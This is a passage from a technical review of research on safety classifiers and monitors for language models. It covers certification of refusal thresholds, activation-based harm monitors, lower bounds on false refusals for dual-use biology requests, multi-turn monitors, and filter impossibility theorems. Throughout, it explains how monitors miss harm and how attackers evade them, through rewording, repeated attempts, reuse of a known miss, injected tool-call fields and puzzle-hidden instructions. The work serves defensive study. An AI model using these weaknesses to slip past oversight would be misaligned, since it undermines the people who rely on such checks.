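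A shift like this can make a threshold miss many more harmful requests without changing the AUC. In the earlier example with two bell curves centred on 0 and 2, a threshold of about 0.35 missed 5% of harmful requests. If both curves move down by 1, the AUC stays at 0.92, but the same threshold misses 26%. Aziz and colleagues found that even one or two labelled examples of each class in the new language often improved the threshold, but certifying a threshold takes many more. In a later experiment they used 32 harmful examples per language. Even if the classifier caught all 32, that would support a ceiling on missed harm no lower than about 9%.

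Some kinds of harm also form tighter groups than others. In *HoloAegis*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail that relies entirely on distances. A small text encoder turns each request into 384 numbers, and the guardrail checks whether the request is closer to typical unsafe examples or to typical safe ones. The researchers compared it with WildGuard, a guard model with seven billion parameters.

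| Test set | AUC of the distance method | AUC of WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (plainly harmful requests) | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| ToxicChat (toxic messages to chatbots) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| XSTest (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and real harmful ones) | 0.62 | 0.98 |

The distance method fails on XSTest because a question about shooting a photo and one about shooting a person use similar words, so the encoder puts them close together. Raising the number of typical examples from 30 to 300 per class to capture finer detail lowered the AUC on XSTest from 0.73 to 0.62. Passing doubtful cases to WildGuard raised the AUC to 0.94, but 96% of requests counted as doubtful. Doing the same on HarmBench lowered the AUC from 0.99 to 0.84, because WildGuard performed worse there than the distance method.

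Li and colleagues suggest that distances work best when the requests in a category resemble each other. Sexual content had an AUC of 0.96, while illegal acts, which combined five different kinds of request, had 0.80. They call this pattern a law, which is too strong for a comparison of six categories. The result also comes from a small text encoder, and a chat model's activations may capture more context.

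### Proving that a whole region is blocked

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a classifier blocks every point in a region around known harmful examples. They defined the region in the space of activations just before the classifier's last step, which, like a linear probe, computes z = w·x + b and the score.

If the region is a box, the proof needs only one point. Let lᵢ and uᵢ be the lowest and highest values of coordinate i in the box. The coordinates can vary independently, so z is smallest when each coordinate with a positive weight is at its lowest and each one with a negative weight is at its highest:

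z(min) = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

The score rises with z, so if this corner scores above the threshold, every other point in the box does too. Suppose the weights are 3 and −1, b is −1, and the box runs from 1 to 2 on the first axis and from 0 to 1 on the second. The worst corner is (1, 1), where z = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the score is 0.73. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the whole box is certified. If the box started at 0.5 on the first axis, its worst corner would score 0.38 and the proof would fail.

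The researchers trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built boxes from 10,000 examples in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech. They rotated the axes to make each box fit tightly, and rotated the weights to match, which keeps the proof exact. They tried one large box, and also several smaller ones around clusters of examples. Both methods left a point inside the boxes that the classifier would allow, for all three classifiers.

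That alone doesn't show that any harmful text gets through. The worst corner of the Llama box combines 4,096 extreme values from many different examples. Perhaps no text produces such a point, and nobody can turn the point back into text to check. Kezins and colleagues therefore ran the classifiers on the original examples, and some scored far below the thresholds. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, whose threshold was 0.80.

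The misses are real if the labels are right. One of the two printed examples is a list of sexist remarks followed by an unrelated reply about news articles, so its label depends on whether the classifier should judge the request or the reply. Running the classifier on all 10,000 examples is enough to find the misses without using a box. A single box around all the examples must fail if any one of them scores below the threshold.

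A certificate would also not cover points outside the box, and most new harmful examples may lie there. In a separate test, the researchers built a box for the Llama classifier from 9,900 harmful examples and found that it contained only 23% of another 100. They take this as a sign that the larger model spreads harmful content over a vast region. However, much of the shortfall could come from the number of coordinates alone. If the coordinates were independent, the earlier formula for boxes would put 86% of new examples inside the box for GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, close to the 83% the researchers measured. For Llama, which has 4,096, the formula gives 44%. Fitting the rotation to the same examples makes the box tighter around them than around new ones, which would reduce the share further. Splitting the Llama box into smaller ones raised the measured share to 28% at most.

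Coverage is therefore a bigger obstacle than certification. A developer could get a certificate for any box by adding a rule that refuses everything inside it, but 77% of new harmful examples would still fall outside.

The researchers also described the harmful examples with a Gaussian mixture, a blend of bell-shaped clouds. If a cloud has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then z follows a bell curve with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The share of the cloud that scores above a threshold t is

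1 − Φ((ln(t/(1 − t)) − mean) / standard deviation),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Averaging over the clouds, weighted by size, gives the share of the mixture that the classifier blocks. The table compares this share with results on 200 test prompts, half of them harmful. Each classifier has a threshold that balances the two errors and a stricter one that catches all 100 harmful prompts. For Llama, the two are the same.

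| Classifier | Threshold | Share of mixture blocked | Harmful test prompts caught | Harmless test prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama | 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 3% |

Kezins and colleagues emphasise that the stricter threshold raises BERT's coverage from 55% to 100%, but it also raises false refusals from 6% to 59%. The mixture figures are also a poor guide to the test results. Llama's mixture figure of 0.80 is worse than GPT-2's 0.37, yet Llama caught more harmful prompts and refused far fewer harmless ones. The formula is exact for the mixture, so this discrepancy probably arises because the mixture doesn't match the real prompts. BERT's 100% is rounded, since at least one of the 10,000 harmful examples scored 0.070, below the stricter threshold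 of 0.13.

### Do internal monitors add anything to the model's own refusals?

A classifier that reads a model's activations could be useful even without a proof if it caught harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 such monitors on 15 open models. The test set contained 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, most of them reworded to look like the opposite class. For example, some harmful requests came with a respectable-sounding justification, and some harmless ones contained a violent word.

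To compare the monitors fairly, the researchers measured the share of harmless requests that each model refused on its own, typically 4.5%, and set each monitor's threshold to flag the same share. The table gives median results for some of the monitors and for other classifiers that don't use the model's activations.

| Method | What it reads | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | activations at the end of the request | 23% |
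| Word-frequency classifier | text only | 24% |
| Linear probe | activations at the end of the request | 31% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | text only | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model | text only | 40% |
| Latent Guard | activations just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests at every layer. Reading the activations just before the reply, instead of at the end of the request, nearly doubled the share of harmful requests it caught. It is unclear whether Latent Guard detects harm better at that point or mainly detects that the model is about to refuse.

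To test whether a monitor's score depends only on the request or also on the model's decision, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests on which two models disagreed. If the score depends only on the request, it will rank these requests the same way in both models, so it can't match the refusals of both. If it depends on the model's decision, each model's score will tend to be higher for the requests that model refuses. They measured this difference with a statistic that is zero for a score shared by all models and about 0.45 to 0.49 for a direct estimate of the model's own probability of refusing. Every monitor that clearly beat the models' refusals had a value of at least 0.25.

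The better monitors were therefore mostly detecting the model's decision to answer or refuse. They can still catch more harmful requests than the model refuses, because they also detect when it nearly refuses. But the researchers identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, which accounts for part of the gain. Of 135 audited replies to harmful requests that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals worded differently.

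A monitor that follows the model's decision is a poor backup, since a disguise that gets the model to answer also lowers the monitor's score. Monitors at the end of the request are more independent, and some caught up to 26% of requests with a respectable-sounding justification, while the models refused only 4.7%. But when harmful requests contained slang, misspellings or other surface changes, the models refused 65% and most of these monitors caught fewer.

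These results are a strong reason not to choose a monitor by its AUC on familiar data. On ordinary held-out requests, every activation monitor had an AUC of at least 0.998, but on the reworded ones, Latent Guard's fell to 0.62 at the end of the request and the best linear probe's to 0.81. The results don't rule out better monitors. The study covered only two positions in the text, both before the reply, whereas the probe in Anthropic's production system also follows the answer as the model writes it. Each threshold also depended on only about 24 flagged harmless requests.

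### The same AUC with different worst cases

Even if an AUC held up on new requests, it wouldn't bound the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses. A one-sided guarantee depends on the lowest-scoring harmful requests, which have little effect on AUC because it averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

Two different classifiers can both have an AUC of 0.98. The first gives harmful and harmless requests scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, with means about 2.9 standard deviations apart. The second ranks 98% of harmful requests above every harmless one and the other 2%, perhaps those that share one disguise, below every harmless one.

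| Ceiling on missed harm | False refusals, two bell curves | False refusals, 2% ranked below everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 28% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 57% | 100% |

The second classifier is perfect with a ceiling of 5%, but has to refuse everything with a ceiling of 1%. A developer who knew only the AUC couldn't tell which classifier they had, and a small test might not reveal it either. If 2% of harmful requests score below everything else, a random sample of 100 harmful requests has a 13% chance of containing none of that 2%.

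The Llama toxicity classifier had an AUC of 0.994 on its 200 test prompts and caught all 100 harmful ones, but the larger collection contained a harmful example that it scored at 0.003. Catching 100 out of 100 supports an upper bound of only about 3% on the miss rate, or up to 300 misses in 10,000 harmful prompts. To block the example scored at 0.003, the developer would have to lower the threshold from 0.80 to below that score and accept any resulting false refusals, or retrain the classifier and look for other harmful examples with low scores.

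## Requests whose harm depends on who asks and what came before

Retraining a classifier can correct a mistake only if something in the request marks it as harmful. A vaccine researcher and someone planning a weapon may use exactly the same words to ask how a virus evades the immune system. Their requests then occupy the same point in any feature space computed from the text, so every boundary puts them on the same side.

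*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) treats the right decision as depending on the text, the user's intent and the context, such as whether the user has authorisation. A classifier that reads only the text cannot directly observe intent or context. How many harmless requests it must refuse depends on how far the texts of harmful and harmless requests overlap.

### A minimum rate of false refusals

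Total variation distance (TV) measures how much harmful and harmless requests differ in the input the classifier receives. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible inputs, between the share of harmful requests that fall in the set and the share of harmless requests that do. TV is 0 if the two kinds of request have the same distribution of inputs, and 1 if they have no inputs in common.

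Now take any refusing rule with a missed-harm rate of at most α. It refuses at least a share 1 − α of harmful requests. The refused inputs are themselves a set, so the share of harmless requests among them can be lower by at most TV. Therefore

false-refusal rate ≥ 1 − α − TV.

With TV = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the rule refuses at least 9% of harmless requests. A larger model or more training data can't lower this figure, because the derivation doesn't depend on how the developer found the rule. Deciding some cases at random doesn't lower it either, because a random rule is a mixture of fixed rules that are all subject to the same limit.

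A simple case reaches the minimum exactly. Suppose 90% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless requests are recognisable as such, and the remaining 10% of each look identical. TV is then 0.9. To miss only 1% of harmful requests, the classifier has to refuse nine-tenths of the look-alikes, and so refuses 9% of all harmless requests.

In other cases even the best rule produces more false refusals than the minimum. For the two bell curves centred on 0 and 2, TV is about 0.68, so keeping missed harm to 5% or less requires at least 27% false refusals. The best threshold produces 36%.

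Raising TV requires new information, because features computed from the text may merge different requests but can't separate identical ones. Suppose the classifier also learns whether a user holds a credential, as in verified access, and that among users who send look-alike requests, 80% of honest ones and 10% of malicious ones hold it. TV rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.97. If the classifier allows look-alike requests from credential holders and refuses the other look-alikes, it still misses 1% of harmful requests but refuses 2% of harmless ones instead of 9%. A credential equally common among honest and malicious users would leave TV at 0.9.

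### Telling a poor classifier from an impossible task

The same inequality gives a way to estimate TV from a test. Any classifier's results show that

TV ≥ 1 − missed-harm rate − false-refusal rate,

apart from sampling error. But poor results don't show that TV is small, because a better classifier might separate the same requests.

For each of five open models, Schwarz computed a harm direction as the difference between average activations on general collections of harmful and harmless requests, then set a threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. Schwarz then tested these probes on 70 pairs of requests on the same topic, one asking for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work. The AUC fell from at least 0.996 on general requests to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. At the same thresholds, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked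 between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones. The highest rate was for a variant of Llama-3.1-8B, whose probe blocked 69 of 70.

Even if that probe had caught every harmful request, its results would imply a TV of only about 0.01. Keeping the old directions but choosing new thresholds on the matched pairs reduced the average of the two error rates to between 23% and 33%, which implies a TV of at least 0.34 to 0.54. New probes trained on matched pairs could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in all three models Schwarz tried. The harmful and harmless texts therefore did differ, and the false refusals came mainly from probes that had learned to recognise dangerous topics.

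Schwarz labelled each request by its content, without checking the sender's real intent or authorisation. The experiment therefore doesn't cover identically worded requests that differ only in who sends them, and training on better pairs would not help with those.

### Dual-use biology

Many biology requests are of this kind, because the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for such research.

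In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic investigated partly because the researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. It found that they belonged to a wider group of scientists who were using Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, and it banned the associated accounts. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company couldn't determine whether the researchers' intentions were benign or malicious, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

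The text of a request might not reveal the military institute or the hidden location. These facts raise TV only if they are more common among malicious researchers than among honest ones. Hiding one's location is weak evidence of malice, because any scientist in a country without access has to do it to use Claude. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Refusing everyone with such ties would therefore mostly block harmless work. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, so outsiders can't check its judgement of individual cases.

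In another case, Claude drafted an entire grant application for a study of genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. But Anthropic acknowledges that the knowledge is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade immunity. If harmful and harmless applications of this kind look the same, TV is 0, and a classifier that misses at most 1% of the harmful ones must refuse at least 99% of the harmless ones.

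TV for a whole subject can hide such areas. It might be 0.9 for biology in general, because of easy cases such as school coursework, but only 0.2 for virology. To miss at most 1% of harmful virology requests, the classifier would then have to refuse at least 79% of harmless ones.

Knowing the user's intent might not be enough to judge whether a request is harmful either. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A system that verified such a researcher's identity and sincerity would still have helped the programme, so it would also need evidence about the institution and the institution's plans for the results.

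Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both enable the benefits and prevent the harm in highly technical dual-use areas, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The lower bound supports the first claim where TV is small, but it applies only to systems that must either answer or refuse. In one of the five cases, the classifiers blocked a researcher's work on bird flu on the stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones for several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help, so the block worked much like fallback to a weaker model.

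### Harm that depends on the conversation

Sometimes the missing information is in the conversation itself. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study conversations that are harmful as a whole even though no single request or answer is harmful. They assume that the same message can appear in a harmless conversation, where the user needs an answer, and in a harmful one, where an answer completes the harm.

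A classifier that reads only the current message must treat both cases alike. If it allows an answer with probability p, the harmful conversation succeeds with probability p, and the harmless user gets help with the same probability. Keeping p at or below 1% therefore means refusing the harmless user at least 99% of the time, which is the lower bound with TV = 0.

A classifier that reads only the last few messages may not have enough information to decide correctly. For any fixed number of recent messages that falls short of the whole conversation, La Malfa and colleagues construct two conversations that differ only in their first message but require opposite decisions at the end. The classifier doesn't read the first message when it makes that final decision, so it decides the same way in both and gets one wrong.

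Their solution is a monitor that updates a running summary of the conversation after every message. The summary needs only enough information to distinguish histories that are safe to answer from those that aren't. They call a history unsafe when answering now could lead to harm even if the system refused every later request. The monitor refuses whenever the history is unsafe.

This prevents all harm because the history was safe at the last request the system answered, and the system refused everything afterwards. By the definition of a safe history, the conversation can't be harmful. If the system answered nothing, the proof must also assume that refusing every request never causes harm.

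If 20 pieces of information matter, the summary may need to distinguish over a million combinations, but 20 yes-or-no entries are enough to do so. Deciding whether a combination is harmful may be harder than storing it. If the monitor can only query a judge about one combination at a time, and harmfulness follows no pattern, checking every combination of 30 remembered items takes about a billion queries. If adding items never makes a harmful combination harmless, one query about all 30 is enough to tell whether any combination is harmful.

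The monitor is also useful to harmless users only if every history in which they need an answer is safe to answer. This can fail in dual-use biology, because a vaccine researcher's complete conversation may be identical to that of someone developing a weapon. A history is unsafe if any possible malicious user could exploit the answer, so the monitor has to refuse the vaccine researcher too. Remembering earlier messages raises TV only when those messages differ between harmful and harmless users.

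### What a monitor with errors can guarantee

Real monitors make mistakes. Let m be the highest probability, over all unsafe histories, that the monitor allows an answer. In a conversation of N turns, harm requires the monitor to allow at least one answer to an unsafe history. The chance of this is at most m at each turn, and adding up the turns gives

P(harmful conversation) ≤ N × m.

This bound holds for every strategy an attacker might use, because m refers to the worst history the attacker could reach. With 50 turns and m = 0.1%, the chance of harm is at most 5%. Keeping it to 1% requires m = 0.02%.

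Similarly, let f be the highest probability that the monitor refuses at a history where a harmless user needs an answer. La Malfa and colleagues prove that harmless users get at least 1 − f times the help they would get with a perfect monitor, however long the conversation is. They conclude that reducing missed harm is especially important in long conversations, even if it leads to more false refusals.

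That conclusion depends on their assumption that the value of a conversation is the sum of the values of its answers. If f is 1%, a user who asks 50 unrelated questions loses at most 1% of the help on average. But if the 50 turns are steps in one programming task that any refusal would ruin, an independent 1% chance of refusal at each step ruins about 39% of such tasks. In that case, false refusals accumulate over a conversation just as missed harm does.

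The bound on harm also requires a much stronger guarantee than the certificates developers can get from calibration data. Those certificates limit an average over a sample of harmful requests, while m is a maximum over all unsafe histories, and the only randomness in it comes from the monitor's own random choices. If a monitor always makes the same decision on the same history, a single missed unsafe history makes m equal to 1 and the bound useless.

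La Malfa and colleagues show how much the two quantities can differ, using a monitor that allows everything and a collection of histories in which unsafe ones are arbitrarily rare. The monitor's average error is arbitrarily small, but an attacker who deliberately produces an unsafe history always succeeds. Requiring a certified low missed-harm rate on harmful examples alone would expose this monitor, but it wouldn't rule out one missed history that an attacker could find and repeat.

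A developer can apply the earlier certificates to whole conversations instead of single turns. If a system prevents the harm in 299 independent harmful conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1% of conversations from the same source. This bound already includes the errors of individual turns, so the developer doesn't need to multiply it by N.

Guaranteeing the worst case without knowing what is harmful can force a monitor to refuse nearly everything. In another theorem by La Malfa and colleagues, there are n possible pieces of information, and one unknown combination of k of them is harmful. Reviewers may check q histories, each containing at most s pieces. Suppose the monitor must flag the harmful combination with probability at least 1 − η, whichever one it is. Then, averaged over the possible harmful combinations, the share of all k-piece combinations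 that are safe but refused is at least

1 − η − (2q·C(s, k) + 1) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pieces out of n. With n = 100, k = 5, s = 10 and η = 1%, even 10,000 checked histories leave this share at 92% or more. As with a hidden pocket of harmful requests, each safe history rules out only a few possibilities. If reviewers could check histories containing 99 of the 100 pieces, 100 checks would identify the harmful combination exactly.

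Learning a rule that is accurate only on average is far easier. For the same 100 pieces, about 7,200 randomly drawn and labelled histories are enough to keep the error rate to at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The learner flags a history only if it contains every piece that all the harmful examples share. This is the closure algorithm with the classes swapped, so it never refuses a safe history but may miss harmful ones.

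La Malfa and colleagues also trained language models to defend themselves over several turns against attacks from another model. They note that a model trained only on harmful conversations could succeed by refusing everything. Their results show a milder trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. On WildJailbreak, a set of requests they hadn't used for training, a Qwen model's rate of successful attacks fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. For a Gemma model, attacks fell from 42.1% to 36.2% and refusals rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. A separate copy of each original model judged whether the attacks had succeeded. These were also trained models without an explicit summary of the conversation, so the theorems don't guarantee their behaviour.

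### When the true label is a choice

One objection to all these guarantees is that harmfulness is partly a matter of policy. Whether a set of instructions would work is a factual question, but people have to choose how much risk justifies refusing them, and they choose differently. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) reports a user study in which 72.6% of participants were inclined to refuse an ambiguous request about pornography, compared with 66.3% for one about bomb-making and only 12.6% for one about gaslighting.

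The choice of policy can remove the lower bound. Suppose a developer forbids every request about making viruses more transmissible, regardless of who sends it or why. Identical requests then always have the same label, because the label depends only on the text, and TV is 1. A perfect classifier would miss no harmful requests and make no false refusals. The vaccine researcher would still be refused, but the refusal would count as correct. A reported false-refusal rate therefore doesn't count refusals of harmless work that the policy forbids.

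A narrow policy can hide missed harm in the same way. In the two remaining biology cases in Anthropic's report, researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins. The biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. Under that policy, the toxin work didn't count as missed harm, and a certificate for the classifier wouldn't have covered it, even though Anthropic included it in a report on biological misuse.

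A change in policy can change a classifier's missed-harm rate even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier misses 5 of 100 forbidden requests, and four of those five are the only requests in the set about one type of toxin. If the developer stops forbidding requests about that type, the classifier misses 1 of 96, and its missed-harm rate falls from 5% to about 1%.

A guarantee is still meaningful when the label is a choice, but it covers how reliably the classifier enforces a particular policy. Someone who rejects that policy needs a new test with different labels. To make that possible, a developer would have to publish the policy along with the certificate, and ideally let independent reviewers relabel the test requests.

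A developer can also certify a classifier under several policies at once. Each policy needs its own test, just as separate ceilings for different subjects do, and the classifier must refuse nearly everything that any of the policies forbids. If one policy forbids a type of request that another requires the system to answer, no classifier can satisfy both, and the developer has to choose between them.

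## Guarantees when traffic changes or users adapt

A classifier certified in January may miss far more harm in June, even if everyone accepts the policy behind the certificate. The missed-harm rate is an average over the harmful requests people send, and those requests can change in two ways. Ordinary drift has causes unrelated to the classifier, such as news of a new toxin or the service opening in another country. Adaptation occurs when people change their requests because the classifier blocked earlier ones.

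### How far a bound can slip

The missed-harm rate changes when the mix of harmful requests changes, not when they merely become more common. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests, and later one in 20 harmful requests is of a new kind that it always misses. Its missed-harm rate is then about 6%. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, give the general limit:

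later missed-harm rate ≤ α + TV.

TV is again the total variation distance, here between the harmful requests in the calibration data and later harmful requests. In the example it is 0.05. The formula is useful only to a developer who knows TV or a tight upper limit on it. Estimating TV requires knowing which new requests are harmful, and a developer who has identified enough harmful ones could use them to certify the threshold again.

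A new certificate also takes time, because somebody has to find hundreds of harmful examples in the new traffic. Until then, the developer has no guarantee for that traffic.

Adaptation can make the bound useless immediately. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker who finds a single error can repeat it. If most people with harmful aims copy one request that the classifier misses, TV and the missed-harm rate are both close to 1. The certificate was correct for the requests it covered, but few people still send them. Recalibrating after ordinary drift can restore the guarantee for as long as the traffic stays the same, but after adaptation it helps only until people find the next error.

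### Repeated attempts

A user whose request is refused can try again with different wording. If each attempt gets through with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts does is

1 − (1 − m)^N.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

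If a user rewords a harmful request up to 100 times, the developer needs a miss rate of about 0.01% per attempt to keep the chance of any version getting past the classifier at 1%. Certifying that rate takes about 30,000 harmful examples without a miss, and the examples would have to resemble the reworded requests.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the result depends heavily on how they are related. In each of these cases, a randomly chosen attempt gets through 1% of the time:

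- The classifier always treats rewordings of a request alike. It lets through every version of 1% of harmful requests and no version of the others. After 100 attempts, the chance of success is still 1%.
- One harmful request in ten is hard to recognise, and each attempt at it has an independent 10% chance. The others never get through. After 100 attempts, the chance is almost exactly 10%.
- Every user has a list of 100 wordings, exactly one of which works, and tries them in turn. The chance is 100%.

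A user who learns from refusals and avoids wordings like those that failed can do better than the formula predicts, so independence is not the worst case.

Jawad and colleagues tested their prompts for language-model judges against repeated attempts. They took 30 attacks at random from the BIPIA test data, prepared up to 100 variants of each, and counted an attack as successful if the judge allowed any variant. With the strictest certified prompt, at most 2 of the 30 attacks (7%) succeeded. With two prompts written without a limit on missed attacks, the success rate reached 80%, within 40 variants for one prompt and within 100 for the other.

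The strictest prompt missed 2% of attacks in the single-attempt test. If each variant of an attack had independently had a 2% chance of getting through, about 87% of the attacks would have succeeded within 100 attempts. The prompt must therefore have blocked nearly every variant of most attacks, as in the first case above. The two weaker prompts missed 33% and 37% of single attacks. If attempts were independent, 80% of attacks would have succeeded against these prompts within five attempts.

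The certificate covers none of this, as Jawad and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the 30 attacks succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20% at 95% confidence. They also used the same variants against every prompt, so the attacker never learned from a refusal. The strict prompt that limited attacks to 2 successes also allowed only 58% of harmless inputs.

### A frozen threshold and a recalibrated one

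Rahman and colleagues studied what happens to a classifier's threshold when the attacks change. They worked with AI agents that act through tool calls, which are structured commands with fields such as a payment's account and amount. Untrusted text from a web page or email can change these fields against the user's wishes. Their classifier scores each field by how much more it resembles the untrusted text than the user's instructions, and intervenes when the score exceeds a threshold.

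In this study, a missed harm is a field that an attacker changed and the classifier allowed. The researchers set a limit on missed harms of 2% of all "target" fields, attacked or not. These fields determine where an action goes. The limit would be easy to meet where attacks are rare, but in the study's data, attackers went after roughly 85–94% of target fields.

When the attacks changed to a form that the score detected poorly, its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. A threshold left unchanged then missed 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. The recalibrated method missed at most 0.06%.

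But with that poor score, recalibration kept missed harm low by blocking or altering 84% of harmless fields. Using a score with an AUC of 0.74 reduced that share only to 77%. Since 0.06% is far below the 2% budget, the recalibrated thresholds may have been stricter than necessary.

The comparison also changes both the calibration and the number of thresholds. The frozen method had one threshold for all fields, while the recalibrated one had a separate threshold for each role a field can play, such as target or message content. In another test, which separates the two effects, the researchers moved the classifier to new attacks and new models in eight combinations, with 20 repetitions.

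| Thresholds for the new conditions | Combinations within the 2% budget | Worst missed harm, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One for all fields, frozen | 58–66% | 2.9–5.2% |
| One per role, frozen | 100% | 0% |
| One per role, recalibrated with the finite-sample correction | 97.5% | 0.8% |
| One per role, recalibrated without it | 89% | 2.9% |

Here recalibration didn't reduce missed harm, because the frozen thresholds for each role were already strict enough. It did provide a guarantee for the new conditions, which a frozen threshold can't provide even if it performs well. Using a separate threshold for each role mattered more, because target fields made up only about 12% of all fields. A 1% budget for missed harm across all fields could therefore permit misses in about 8% of target fields.

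The researchers also made the scores gradually noisier over nine stages. With a single frozen threshold, missed harm rose from 1.7% to 5.7%, while recalibrating at each stage kept it between 0.1% and 0.5%. A frozen threshold for the target role stayed within its 2% budget until TV reached about 0.41. The formula's upper bound at that point was 43%. The bound can be far above the actual rate under ordinary drift because nothing concentrates that drift on the classifier's mistakes.

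There is less evidence about users who adapt. In one test, the attacker chose the least detectable of several successful attacks, from families absent from the calibration data. A single frozen threshold missed 3.6–6.5% of the attacks, while the method with a separate threshold for each role missed none. But the test replayed recorded sessions, so attackers could not respond to being blocked, and it excluded attacks optimised by computer against the model.

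The protection also reduced how many tasks the agents completed. Without a defence, they completed 35.1%. With a separate threshold for each role, they completed 9.9% if the system rejected every flagged call, and 25.2% if it restored the flagged fields to trusted values. The last two figures are estimates, because the agents didn't continue after an intervention.

### Filters that can't keep up with the model

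Recalibration works only if somebody can tell which of the new requests are harmful. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models a fast classifier can't tell. The paper studies filters, refusing classifiers that see a model's input or output text but not its internal activations.

Their main theorem starts with any language model and any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. It shows that there is a modified model, and a source of adversarial prompts, with these properties:

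- On the harmless prompts, the modified model nearly always behaves exactly like the original.
- The adversarial prompts get it to produce harmful answers.
- No filter that runs much faster than the modified model can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the harmless ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Their creator can make them quickly, but others need a long, fixed number of steps to solve them. For example, starting with 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can get there faster by multiplying 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, finding that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and computing 2^4 = 16.

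With very large primes, nobody knows a practical way to recover the factors, so anyone who doesn't already have them must do the squarings one after another. More computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the last. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists, but decades of experience in cryptography support that assumption. Ball and colleagues' construction hides the harmful instruction in such a puzzle, which the modified model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

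"Indistinguishable" here doesn't mean identical. With unlimited time, a filter could solve the puzzles and separate nearly all adversarial prompts from harmless ones, so the TV between them is close to 1. It means that every filter within the time limit refuses both kinds of prompt at almost the same rate. If a is the largest difference that any such filter achieves, then

false-refusal rate ≥ 1 − missed-harm rate − a.

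This is the earlier minimum on false refusals, with *a* in place of TV. If *a* is 0.1%, a filter that misses only 1% of the adversarial prompts must refuse at least 98.9% of the harmless prompts it can't distinguish from them.

Ball and colleagues prove three related theorems under different assumptions. In the table, a filter is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

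| What the filter checks | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail | What else the theorem requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | time-lock puzzles | those much faster than the model | a model built to solve the puzzles |
| Prompts | one-way functions | all efficient ones | a model that shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Prompts | public-key encryption | all efficient ones | a model with a published key and a matching private one |
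| Outputs | time-lock puzzles | all efficient ones, even if slower than the model | a kind of harm that neither filter nor model can measure |

They also extend the argument to filters that rewrite prompts instead of refusing them.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that some models exist which no filter of a certain kind can protect. They do not show that any model in use is one of them, and Ball and colleagues describe the models they construct as contrived. The conference version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), also has a more modest title. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) told general readers something broader, that filtered systems can never be completely safe.

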